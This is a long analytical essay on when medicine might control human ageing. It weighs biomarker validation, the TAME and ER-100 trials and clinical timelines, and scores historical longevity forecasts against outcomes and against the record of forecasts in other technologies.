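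A biomarker can replace illness or death as the outcome of a trial only if treatments that improve the biomarker also make people healthier or longer-lived. Grey hair, for example, is more common in people who will die soon, but dyeing it doesn't help them live longer. The FDA wants several trials in which a treatment changed both the biomarker and the outcome that matters to patients, and in which larger changes in one went with larger changes in the other. For ageing, those trials would need a treatment known to work in people. The Delphi study of trial outcomes concludes that an accepted biomarker is unlikely before a trial has shown that a treatment benefits patients in this way. The first successful drug will therefore probably have to be tested without one, and a biomarker would shorten only the trials of later drugs.

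Perri and colleagues ran a separate Delphi study to choose biomarkers for research. They invited 460 experts, of whom 116 completed the first round, 87 the second and 60 the third. Fourteen biomarkers reached the required 70% agreement. Nine are familiar clinical measurements, including grip strength, walking speed, balance and blood pressure. Four are substances in the blood, such as the inflammation marker C-reactive protein, and the last is the epigenetic clock, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA.

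Agreement that a biomarker is worth measuring falls far short of proving that it can substitute for death as a trial outcome. Members voted only on biomarkers they knew about, so some of the 14 may have qualified on the votes of a small group of enthusiasts. In the panel on trial outcomes, 94% agreed that no single biomarker could settle whether a treatment had slowed ageing.

The clocks have attracted the most excitement because treatments can change them within months. *Human age reversal* (Johnson, English and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from human trials. In one, overweight people with low vitamin D who took supplements had clock readings about 1.9 years younger than those on a placebo. In another, ten men took metformin and two hormones, growth hormone and DHEA, for a year. Their readings fell by about two years, although that trial had no placebo group.

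If the vitamin D result meant that people really were 1.9 years younger, their death rate should have fallen by about 15%. A five-year trial of vitamin D in nearly 26,000 Americans found no reduction in deaths. The comparison is imperfect because most of the volunteers already had enough vitamin D, but it shows why a younger reading is not yet good evidence of a longer life. Clocks can also miss an effect. Rapamycin lowered clock readings in mice but not in marmosets, although preliminary results suggest that marmosets live longer on the drug. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom worked for the longevity company Tally Health, accept that more research is needed to establish what a lower reading means clinically.

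ARPA-H is now paying for some of that research. Its PROSPR programme has committed up to $144 million to seven teams, which will look for measurements that respond to treatment early and predict later illness. UT San Antonio will receive up to $38 million of this over five years for its trial of rapamycin and two diabetes drugs. Since the FDA wants evidence from several trials, it probably won't accept a biomarker of ageing before the early 2030s.

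### TAME: eleven years without a first patient

The TAME trial of metformin shows how long a trial can take to begin even when its design is ready. Its leaders discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015, and press reports that winter said the trial was expected to start in 2016. By 2019 Nir Barzilai had persuaded the FDA to accept the design and had raised much of the money, but he was still looking for the rest, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. A later Fight Aging! post, *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*, reports the same problem. The trial's official page, the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*, describes six years of research at 14 sites with more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79, and still carries an appeal for donors.

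If TAME had begun in 2016, it would have finished in about 2022. If it begins in 2027, it will finish in about 2033. In the eleven years since 2015, the starting date has moved back by eleven years, so its slippage, the number of years a date moves back per calendar year, is 1.

Most of this delay came from a lack of funding, not from biology or the FDA. The trial's planners chose metformin partly because it is cheap, but its patents have expired, so no company could earn back the cost of the trial. Eric Morgen of BioAge told the May 2026 meeting that ageing drugs in general have the same problem, because long prevention trials cost so much that companies develop the drugs for single diseases instead. With more money, TAME could have started years ago, which supports de Grey's complaint about funding, but money would not have shortened the six years of follow-up.

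Meanwhile, the case for metformin has weakened. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on 1,173 people who had taken part in the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large American trial, two decades earlier. Compared with those given a placebo, people assigned to diet and exercise had developed less chronic disease, but those given metformin had developed just as much. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and everyone in the trial had been at high risk of diabetes. Still, if TAME had started on time and failed, researchers would have known by about 2022 and could have moved on to a better drug.

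### The first people to receive partial reprogramming

ER-100 is a single injection of a harmless virus that carries three genes into the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. In the laboratory, these three genes and a fourth can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. Life Biosciences left out the fourth gene, which promotes cell division. The three genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, for eight weeks in the trial.

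The trial can take up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* gives an age range of 40 to 85 and up to five years of follow-up. The company presented the trial's first results, from three people with glaucoma who all received the lowest dose, at an eye doctors' conference in October 2026.

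None of the three patients had a serious side effect by day 56, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. The company attributes the milder side effects to the injection, the steroids patients also took, or earlier conditions. In two patients, at least 28% of the points in a visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, so these patients could detect fainter lights there. The trial's safety board has recommended tripling the dose for the next group.

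These results are encouraging about safety but provide little evidence yet of whether the treatment works. The trial has no control group. Patients press a button when they see a light, so their scores can rise with practice or concentration, and readings from damaged parts of the eye vary a lot between tests. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) points out that the company has not released full maps of the visual field, the average change across it, or the patients' scores on an ordinary eye chart. The doxycycline course also ended on day 56, so nobody outside the company knows whether the improvement lasts once the genes are off.

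Cancer is the main fear, because a cell that reverts too far towards a stem cell may start to multiply. In Scientific American's *World-first*, Matt Kaeberlein says "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", though he thinks the eye is a good place to start. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, the company's chief scientific officer, told the magazine that the company is not trying to rejuvenate the whole body at this point.

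The main part of the trial should end in 2027, and follow-up will continue until 2032. The treatment reached its first patient more than five years after the key mouse experiments were published in 2020. At the average pace of drug development, it would be approved in late 2036, and only for an eye disease.

### What faster discovery would save

Suppose that discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten, which is close to the averages. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the five years become six months, but the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Even instant discovery would leave ten years of testing. To make the whole process ten times as fast, testing would have to shrink to one year as well.

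If proving an effect on ageing takes 20 years, faster discovery matters even less, cutting the total time from 25 years to 20.5. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery, and he argues that powerful AI would bring both.

Faster discovery also helps by letting researchers test many drugs at once instead of starting again after each failure. If every drug has an 8% chance of approval, 28 would have to enter trials together for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. If using AI to choose targets raised each drug's chance to 30%, seven would be enough. But several drugs against ageing may fail together because they rest on the same mistaken idea, so the true numbers are probably higher.

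### What would have to change for the early dates to hold

The best hope for an early date is a treatment with a very large effect. If a treatment gave 80-year-olds the death risk of 60-year-olds, a trial with about 130 people in each group and two years of follow-up would be enough to show that it saved lives, under the assumptions used for the table above. This is Amodei's point that strong drugs need only small trials. It applies particularly well to damage repair, which is meant to help people who are already old. But nobody has produced an effect this large, even in mice.

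For weaker treatments, optimists want regulators to accept evidence sooner. Morgen described a draft law linked to the Kitalys Institute, a non-profit, that would allow provisional approval of treatments aimed at two or more age-related diseases while their makers collected more data. Loyal is already using a similar route for its dog drugs. XPRIZE Healthspan, the competition behind Diamandis's prize, has attracted 789 teams, and its organisers expected at least ten to begin one-year trials in 2026. If a treatment clearly improved people's strength, thinking and immunity in one of these trials, and the FDA accepted that as a benefit, an approval in the early 2030s would be plausible, though it would not show that the treatment lengthened life.

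Others want patients to have access before the large trials. Montana passed a law in 2025 that lets licensed clinics sell experimental treatments after only phase 1. This could bring a treatment that works to some people years earlier, which matters if escape velocity has to start with only a few people. But clinics that sell a treatment have no placebo group, so buyers could wait a long time to find out whether it works.

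Kurzweil's date of 2032 is about six years away. To meet it, a treatment would have to be in human trials already, or start them very soon and finish them in about half the usual time. De Grey's date of 2040 leaves time for one full round of testing at the average pace if testing starts by mid-2030. Later treatments need not each add another ten years, because companies can test several generations at the same time. But if researchers can design the second generation only after seeing what the first leaves unrepaired in old people, the trials will have to run one after another.

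## How earlier forecasts of control over ageing turned out

Kurzweil's forecast of 2032 and de Grey's of 2040 leave little time for testing, and earlier forecasters also expected quick results. Enough of their dates have passed to compare their forecasts with what happened, but many older predictions can't be scored because they gave no date. In 1925, for example, a writer in Popular Science suggested that people might soon live for 1,000 years, according to the magazine's *100 years ago, scientists predicted we'd live to 1,000 years old*.

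### The RAND panel of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts about the next fifty years for the RAND Corporation's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The 82 were spread over six panels, on subjects from automation to war. A panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so the date for ageing came from roughly fifteen people.

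The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that the world badly needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each expert estimated the chance of each item arriving in several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave it a 50% chance of having arrived. In the last two rounds, the experts saw the group's answers on disputed items, and those who disagreed gave reasons, which Gordon and Helmer passed on. The experts never met as a group, so a forceful speaker couldn't sway the others.

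One item was chemical control of ageing that would add 50 years to the human lifespan. This is far more demanding than the 25-year gain in the Metaculus question. Under the formula for American men, adding 50 years to life expectancy would require cutting death rates by almost 99% at every age.

Later accounts commonly give the panel's median date as 2050, but the British gerontologist Alex Comfort (1970), in *Gerontology*, gave it as 2023. The original chart compresses the years after 2020, which may explain the difference. The 2050 date is still 24 years away, but 2023 has passed without any such drug.

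The dates could also change a lot between rounds. The median date for widespread use of drugs that alter personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question, and they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new wording.

The panel's other forecasts help show how far to trust its date for ageing. It expected controlled fusion power by 1986 and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by 1994, but as of 2026 no power station runs on fusion and there is no general vaccine. The panel also expected chemical correction of some inherited defects to be feasible by 2000, and that year doctors in Paris did report that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of two infants with an inherited disorder.

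*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review, lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the successes and notes that ageing is still uncontrolled. Some of the 1964 experts' forecasts put events too late. They expected the world to have 8 billion people by 2100, and it passed that number in 2022. However, two of their harder technical forecasts are already more than thirty years late. A similar delay would move control of ageing from 2050 to the 2080s.

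### Alex Comfort's three dates

Comfort is best known for writing *The Joy of Sex*, but he was also one of the leading gerontologists of his day. He published an article called "Longer Life by 1990?" in 1969, and in February 1970 he spoke to Scotland's Faculty of Actuaries. In the talk he predicted that:

- researchers would be running an experiment to delay ageing in people by 1975, which he called virtually certain;
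- they would probably know of something that slowed human ageing by 1985, if one of the methods that worked in rodents also worked in people;
- they would have a proven way of extending vigorous life by up to 20% by 1990, given "some decent human experimentation".

He expected the treatment to be cheap and to spread around the world about as fast as antibiotics had.

Comfort's reasoning was close to that of today's geroscientists. Simple diets and chemicals had lengthened rodents' lives by 20–40%, and he thought that similar methods would probably work in people and that researchers didn't need to know why a treatment worked before using it. To avoid waiting decades for deaths, he proposed measuring several dozen signs of ageing, such as skin elasticity, hearing and mental speed, in treated and untreated people. He thought a trial with 100 to 500 volunteers, most likely men aged about 50,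 would need only three to five years.

The experiment Comfort called virtually certain did not happen by 1975. The nearest match is CALERIE, an American trial in which researchers asked healthy adults to eat a quarter less for two years and measured many signs of ageing. Its main phase began enrolling in 2007, 32 years after his date. *"Post-Protean" Public Health and the Geroscience Hypothesis*, which supports Comfort's general approach, accepts that progress was much slower than he predicted.

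Comfort's forecasts for 1985 and 1990 are harder to score because both were conditional. Human trials of the rodent methods hardly began in those years, so nobody found out whether they would have worked. Still, Comfort had described his 1975 and 1985 forecasts as the slowest progress he expected if American funding merely stayed level. He had allowed for scientific bad luck but not for the trials failing to take place.

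He also had a reason to sound confident. *Anticipatory Measure*, a history of his work, explains that the institutions he depended on doubted that gerontology could change the human lifespan, which threatened his laboratory. In the 1950s Comfort had thought ageing too varied to measure in one person, but he developed his set of tests while trying to save the laboratory, which closed in 1973. When the history was written, there was still no validated measure of biological ageing in use.

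Comfort told the actuaries that his dates agreed "reasonably well" with two Delphi studies. One, by the drug company Smith, Kline and French, had produced a median date of 1993 for a significant extension of life through control of ageing. The other was by RAND, and he gave its date as 2023. His own date of 1990 was close to the drug company's but 33 years earlier than RAND's. The company's date also passed without a treatment. Even when experts forecast well, events come later than their median date half the time, so a delay of a few years would mean little, but the treatment is now 33 years late.

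### From 140 years to 800

Some forecasts of the 1970s were much bolder. In an essay from late in the decade, partly reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Past*, the writer said that many cautious scientists thought lifespan could be doubled, tripled or extended indefinitely "in this generation". The essay's main example was the chemist Johan Bjorksten, who thought that cross-links between large molecules caused ageing. In 1973 the most optimistic forecast the writer could find in Bjorksten's work was that people might soon live to 140. In 1977 Bjorksten told the San Francisco Chronicle that he expected to see human life extended to 800 years.

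Bjorksten gave no year in either case, and he died in 1995. His figure had risen almost sixfold in four years, although no treatment had lengthened anyone's life in that time. The essay presented the higher figure as evidence of accelerating progress, but the increase showed only that Bjorksten had become more hopeful. If "in this generation" meant about thirty years, the essay's own forecast was due by about 2007.

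Fight Aging! blames the failure of these forecasts on primitive technology and the lack of any likely source for the huge sums needed. It argues that someone could have proposed most of de Grey's programme in the 1970s, but that carrying it out then, even in mice, would have needed a project on the scale of the space programme. The article, published in 2009, estimated that the cost had by then fallen to about a billion dollars over ten years. This fall is a good reason to expect faster progress now, but it doesn't show that the remaining work is small enough to finish by 2040.

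### Dates for the early 21st century

In February and March 1988, the magazine *Cryonics* published "The Future of Medicine", in which Mike Darwin and Steve Harris looked about twenty years ahead. Cryonicists store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them, so they have a personal interest in getting such forecasts right. Darwin and Harris expected slow progress against ageing, but predicted that drugs would restore some of the normal repair of brain cells by the early years of the 21st century. They also predicted that doctors would be able to achieve "significant rejuvenation" of skin, bone and the immune system by the century's early decades.

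No drug restores an ageing brain in this way. The forecast for bone was more accurate. In 2002 the FDA approved teriparatide, which treats osteoporosis by stimulating the growth of new bone. Teriparatide is a fragment of a natural hormone, the type of drug the two writers had in mind, but it does not make the whole skeleton young again. Nothing comparable exists yet for the immune system.

Darwin later concluded that the article's forecasts had probably been worst in his own speciality, reviving the brain after the heart stops. He also recalled thinking as he wrote that almost none of it would happen in twenty years, but feeling he had to come up with something. Forecasters can therefore publish earlier dates than they believe.

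Optimists gained better evidence in the 1990s. According to *Inflated expectations*, researchers had found that changing a single gene could lengthen the lives of worms, flies and mice, and related mechanisms seemed to exist across much of the animal kingdom.

The physician Michael Fossel (1997) predicted in *Reversing Human Aging* that "within the next two decades we will extend the healthy human life-span indefinitely". He based this on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. In early 1998 researchers reported that adding telomerase let human cells in a dish keep dividing well past their usual limit. This fitted Fossel's theory but did not show that telomerase could keep a person young. His deadline passed in 2017, and *The longevity dividend* confirms that no drug has yet greatly extended both lifespan and healthspan in people. Fossel's forecast is the clearest failure among these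 forecasts because it promised a very large effect and was not conditional on funding.

### RAND asks again

About forty years after its first study, RAND asked medical experts which inventions might change the cost of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. *Health Status and Medical Treatment of the Future Elderly* (Goldman, Hurd and colleagues, 2003) reports the answers of a panel on ageing and cancer. One item was a "mythical compound" that would add 10 to 20 years of life by doing for people what calorie restriction does for rodents.

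The panel put the chance of having such a compound at 0–15% within ten years and 0–50% within twenty. Both periods have now ended without one. The ten-year forecast therefore looks sensible, but the twenty-year forecast deserves little credit because its range was so wide that it would have been consistent with either outcome.

The experts also thought that people might have to take the compound for more than thirty years before it helped. So a drug that people began taking in 2003 might still have shown no benefit in 2026, even if it worked. Like Metaculus's question about escape velocity, this question might have had no clear answer for decades.

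The same panel was more confident about cancer. It gave a 70–100% chance that doctors would be using drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels within ten years, and expected them to cure 10–50% of patients whose cancer had spread. The FDA approved the first such drug in 2004, but these drugs usually slow cancer instead of curing it. The panel also gave a 50–60% chance that drugs blocking telomerase would be in use against solid tumours within ten years. The FDA did not approve a telomerase blocker until 2024, and it approved that drug for a group of blood cancers, not solid tumours. The panel expected too much from both types of cancer drug, but it was right to rate the ageing compound as less likely than either.

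RAND has checked two of its other panels from that time. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked new experts to judge predictions made in 2001 about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. They found 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or at least right about the direction of change, and listed three breakthroughs that the panels had missed. The result shows that medical experts can make useful twenty-year forecasts, at least about familiar diseases. However, getting the direction right is an easy test, and treatments for these diseases were much further along than any treatment for ageing.

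### How far the dates have moved

Forecasts that are not yet due can still be checked for slippage, but only by comparing dates given for the same event. The table therefore leaves out Kurzweil's date for nanorobots that beat ageing and de Grey's date for the first therapies that add a few decades of life.

| Forecaster and event | Earlier date | Later date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: escape velocity for the most health-conscious | 2029 (given in 2016) | 2032 (given in June 2026) | 0.3 |
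| De Grey: at least an even chance of escape velocity | 2036 (March 2021) | 2040 (early 2026) | About 0.8 |
| Metaculus: a country reaches escape velocity | February 2058 (autumn 2024) | May 2054 (October 2025) | About −4 |
| Metaculus: lifespans rise faster than 0.75 years per year | November 2061 (July 2025) | September 2063 (June 2026) | About 2 |

The Metaculus figures mostly show how unreliable slippage is over a short period, especially when the people answering change.

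Kurzweil's slippage of 0.3 comes from one sudden change. His date did not move between 2016 and early 2024, then moved by three years in little more than a year. His date for human-level AI, however, has been 2029 since 1999, a slippage of 0. The two forecasts began to diverge only when 2029 was about five years away, by which time a treatment would normally have been in human trials.

De Grey's figure is less certain because he says "at least" 50%. If he now thinks the chance by 2040 is well above even, his median date is earlier than 2040 and has moved less. But he said "12 to 15 years" in about 2024 and again in 2026, which is a slippage of one year per year.

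His forecast for mice also slipped. In 2004 he gave 2014 as the date for trebling the animals' remaining life, and in 2025 he gave 2028 for only doubling it. The date moved back 14 years in 21, or about 0.7 years per year, and the slippage would be at least that large for the original target. Both dates depended on funding that mostly never came, so the delay is better evidence of a funding shortfall than of how hard the biology is.

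If a forecast date keeps slipping at the same rate, that rate can be used to estimate roughly when the event would arrive. At a slippage of 0.8, the date moves back 0.8 years for every year that passes, so the event gets only 0.2 years closer. De Grey's date of 2040 is 14 years away, so at that rate the event would arrive after 14 / 0.2 = 70 years, in 2096. At a slippage of 0.6, it would arrive in 2061. Kurzweil's date of 2032, at a slippage of 0.3, would become about 2035. A small change in slippage can move the result by decades, and two interviews are far too few to measure slippage precisely. The calculation mainly shows why a date that has already moved by several years deserves less trust than one that has not moved.

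### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary renamed himself FM-2030, partly because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died in 2000, aged 69. Critics of optimistic forecasts often suspect wishful thinking when forecasters expect a treatment for ageing to arrive just before they would otherwise die.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned the suspicion into a rule in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. The Maes-Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the journalist Joel Garreau, holds that most hopeful forecasts about future technology give dates just within the forecaster's lifetime. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates on which people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with the years in which they would turn 70. According to another researcher's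 account of the talk, the dates matched for everyone.

Maes didn't keep her data, so nobody can check it. Kelly later collected forecasts of the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Only about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. He also suggested that forecasts may fall within the forecaster's lifetime for an innocent reason, because people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death.

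Researchers have since tested the law on forecasts of AI. In an early check of 65 forecasts, described in *AI timeline predictions*, they assumed that each forecaster would live to 80 and looked at whether the predicted date came before then. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied 95 forecasts. They found no support for the law, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but many of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

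AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a more direct test on a later version of the collection. If people chose dates just before their own deaths, the predicted wait should be about a year shorter for each extra year of age, so age and wait should have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

This evidence may not apply to ageing, because a treatment for ageing might directly save lives and human-level AI would not. AI Impacts accepts that the law could still hold for inventions that would save the forecaster's life. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a large collection of ageing forecasts, but a few well-known ones show what such a test would have to distinguish.

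| Forecaster and event | Made in | Years ahead | Forecaster's age at the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell: research adds thirty years of useful life | 1949 | 20 | 59 |
| Comfort: a proven way to add up to 20% to vigorous life | 1970 | 20 | 70 |
| Fossel: healthy life extended indefinitely | 1997 | 20 | About 67 |
| Kurzweil: escape velocity for the health-conscious | 2016 | 13 | 81 |
| De Grey: an even chance of escape velocity | 2021 | 15 | 73 |

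All five dates fall within a plausible lifetime, as the Maes-Garreau law predicts. But Campbell, Comfort and Fossel all looked twenty years ahead, although Campbell was 38 when he wrote and Comfort was 50. Someone who always says "twenty years" will choose a date within their own lifetime until they are about 60, whether or not they are thinking of themselves. The table fits this habit, which is also found in AI forecasts, at least as well as it fits the law. Kurzweil, the oldest of the five, gave the shortest wait, but one case isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

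The 1964 panel is evidence against the law. An expert aged 45 in 1964 would have been 104 in 2023 and would be 131 in 2050, so on either version of the median, most of the panel probably expected to die first. Selection alone could explain the gap between these experts and the people in the table, because people who expect to benefit from a treatment are more likely to campaign for it and to become known for predicting when it will arrive. When asked whether he would live to see the end of ageing, de Grey thought his chances "not bad at all", as quoted in *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*.

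A forecaster with a personal stake can still be right. If treatments really were twenty years away, honest middle-aged forecasters would also name dates within their own lifetimes. A better warning sign of bias is a predicted date that keeps moving later as the forecaster ages, which is hard to explain by evidence alone unless the person keeps discovering new obstacles.

### How much should the misses count?

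Most of the failed forecasts were made by a similar method. Forecasters took a promising result in animals or cells and assumed that it would carry over to people within about twenty years. Suppose that someone in 1970 gave this method a 50% chance of being sound, and expected half of its dates to come true if it was sound but only one in twenty if it was not. Four misses in a row would reduce that chance to about 7%.

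That calculation treats the misses as independent, but the forecasters relied on many of the same experiments and faced the same shortage of money. If the four misses count as two independent ones, the chance falls to about 22%. Either way, someone who uses the same method today should explain what has changed. De Grey can point to better tools and to mouse experiments that combine several treatments, and Kurzweil and Amodei can point to AI. Those are real differences from 1970, though Comfort and Fossel could also point to recent discoveries that earlier optimists lacked.

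The missed forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether medicine can ever control ageing. Comfort's forecast of 1990 was wrong, but that rules out only a treatment by 1990. These forecasts usually failed because the trial never took place or the treatment never got beyond cells and animals, not because researchers gave a promising treatment to people for long enough and found that it did nothing.

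The written record also makes past experts look more optimistic than they were, because people who expected nothing soon rarely said so. Diamandis's collection has the same bias today. Comfort mentioned that a third of the respondents in one of the two Delphi studies thought research on controlling ageing was unnecessary. If most of Comfort's colleagues privately expected nothing by 1990, most of them were right, but there is now no way to know how many did.

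Surveys also record the opinions of some people who would never have volunteered a date. In 1964 a RAND panel gave a distant date, and in 2003 another gave a low probability for the next ten years. Both forecasts have held up better than Comfort's or Fossel's. But another survey, the Smith, Kline and French panel, gave a median date of 1993, only three years later than Comfort's.

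## How the record compares with forecasts of other technologies

Most of the dates forecast for a treatment for ageing have passed without one. Most long-range forecasts fail whatever the subject, so these failures count less heavily against today's forecasts than they would if forecasters of other technologies usually did better.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts mark each item on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that might still happen, and 4 or 5 for one that was plainly wrong. About 45% of the items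 passed, meaning their average mark was 2 or better.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field, including health and biotechnology.

Item 44 on the list was a general and substantial rise in life expectancy, with postponement of ageing and limited rejuvenation. American life expectancy rose from about 70 years in 1967 to about 77 in 2000. Death rates among the very old also fell, so a generous judge might accept that ageing had been postponed a little, but nobody had been rejuvenated. Two related items, short human hibernation (hours or days) and long human hibernation (months or years), were among the four that Albright's judges rated lowest.

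The futurist Andy Hines thought 45% looked low, because he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts and Kurzweil claims 78% for his. Hines scored the 100 items himself and judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. A looser standard can give a much higher score. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of H. G. Wells's forecasts from 1901 were "at least partly" right.

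Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed Albright's results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). He points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. The book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five, meaning a chance of between one in six and five in six. They must therefore have given every item on the main list a chance of more than five in six.

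The second list included true artificial intelligence, practical fusion energy and the extension of life to between 100 and 150 years. None of the three had arrived by 2000. By late 2026, AI could do much of what Kahn and Wiener might have meant, but practical fusion energy and life extension on that scale had still not been achieved.

### More than 400 forecasts with dates

Muehlhauser later commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and managed to check 435 of them. All were for at least ten years ahead. About 30% were about technology, and the others covered population, the economy, energy and similar subjects.

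Mullins usually counted a forecast as a success if it missed by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The table gives the results for the main methods, excluding 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% |
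| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |

Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so the 17% may be weak evidence about expert panels in general. It is lower than the 21% that Mullins calculated for a random guess, although the difference could be due to chance. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is not convinced by the comparison with guessing. The calculation assumes that every event happens within a 59-year period, which is far from certain for a cure for ageing.

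Vague wording makes the scores even less reliable. For example, RAND's forecast of "general immunization" was wrong if the experts meant one vaccine against everything, but if they meant separate vaccines for many diseases, doctors already had several in 1964.

Mullins found almost the same success rate for short and long forecasts, about a third for those of up to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. But the rule for counting a forecast as successful allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year forecast, so the longer forecasts were less precise. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that shorter forecasts were more accurate.

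Both studies also found that events came early about as often as late. This comparison leaves out the worst failures, because an event that has never happened has no arrival date. In Mullins's table, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, and those 19 events arrived an average of about six years earlier than predicted.

Under the same 30% rule, Campbell's ageing forecast for 1969 had to come true by 1975 to count as a success, Comfort's for 1990 by 1996, Fossel's for 2017 by 2023, and the Smith, Kline and French panel's for 1993 by about 2000. All four failed. But technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded only 37% of the time, and at that rate four in a row would fail about 16% of the time, so the record on ageing is poor but not clearly worse than normal.

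RAND's own forecast about ageing is still open under this rule. Its deadline is late 2040 if the panel's median date was 2023, or late 2075 if it was 2050.

### How much expertise helps

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise made predictions slightly more accurate at most, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. If the same holds for ageing, a gerontologist's forecast deserves little more weight than a well-read outsider's.

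More recent evidence is mixed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored political forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead (*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, 2024). Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptical forecast is not necessarily more accurate. People were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself. Forecasts of when the first drug that slows ageing will arrive should therefore be more reliable than forecasts of when life expectancy will reach 100, which also depends on how well the drug works and how many people take it.

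In a 1999 Delphi study by the Society of Actuaries, 115 members answered 25 multiple-choice questions, mostly about 2010. In *Delphi Study 2000*, Wolzenski (2013) compared their answers with what happened. The actuaries did best where a trend continued. For example, 82% correctly predicted that American life expectancy would rise from 76.5 years in 1997 to between 77 and 79 in 2010; the actual figure was 78.7.

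The actuaries' worst answer was on AIDS. The death rate fell from 13 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 3 in 2010, and only 2% of them expected it to drop below 5. Yet doctors had been using effective combinations of drugs since 1996, three years before the survey. Only 26% of the actuaries foresaw how far deaths from heart disease would fall.

AIDS caused too few deaths for this mistake to make the forecast of life expectancy wrong. A drug that slowed ageing would reduce deaths from most causes, so actuaries who missed it would get life expectancy wrong. Their good record on ordinary trends is a reason to trust their forecasts of a future without such a drug, but it doesn't show that they would predict one. Almost all of them (96%) expected life expectancy to be at least 80 in 2050.

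### Fusion, gene therapy and AI

Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology that always seems to be about the same number of years away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. RAND's panel later predicted it for 1986. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, they planned to switch it on in 2016. By 2016 they expected to do so in 2025, a slippage of 0.9 years per year. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting fuller research in 2034 instead.

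Fusion has still made progress. In 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in. But powering the lasers took roughly 100 times as much energy as the pellet released, so a fusion power station was still a long way off.

Gene therapy also arrived late. In 1990 American doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial, who had an inherited immune disorder. At the average pace of drug development, a treatment would have reached the market in about 2001. In 1999 a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died after receiving a gene therapy, and several children whom doctors had successfully treated in Paris later developed leukaemia. European regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. The basic idea was sound, but researchers needed safer ways to deliver the genes.

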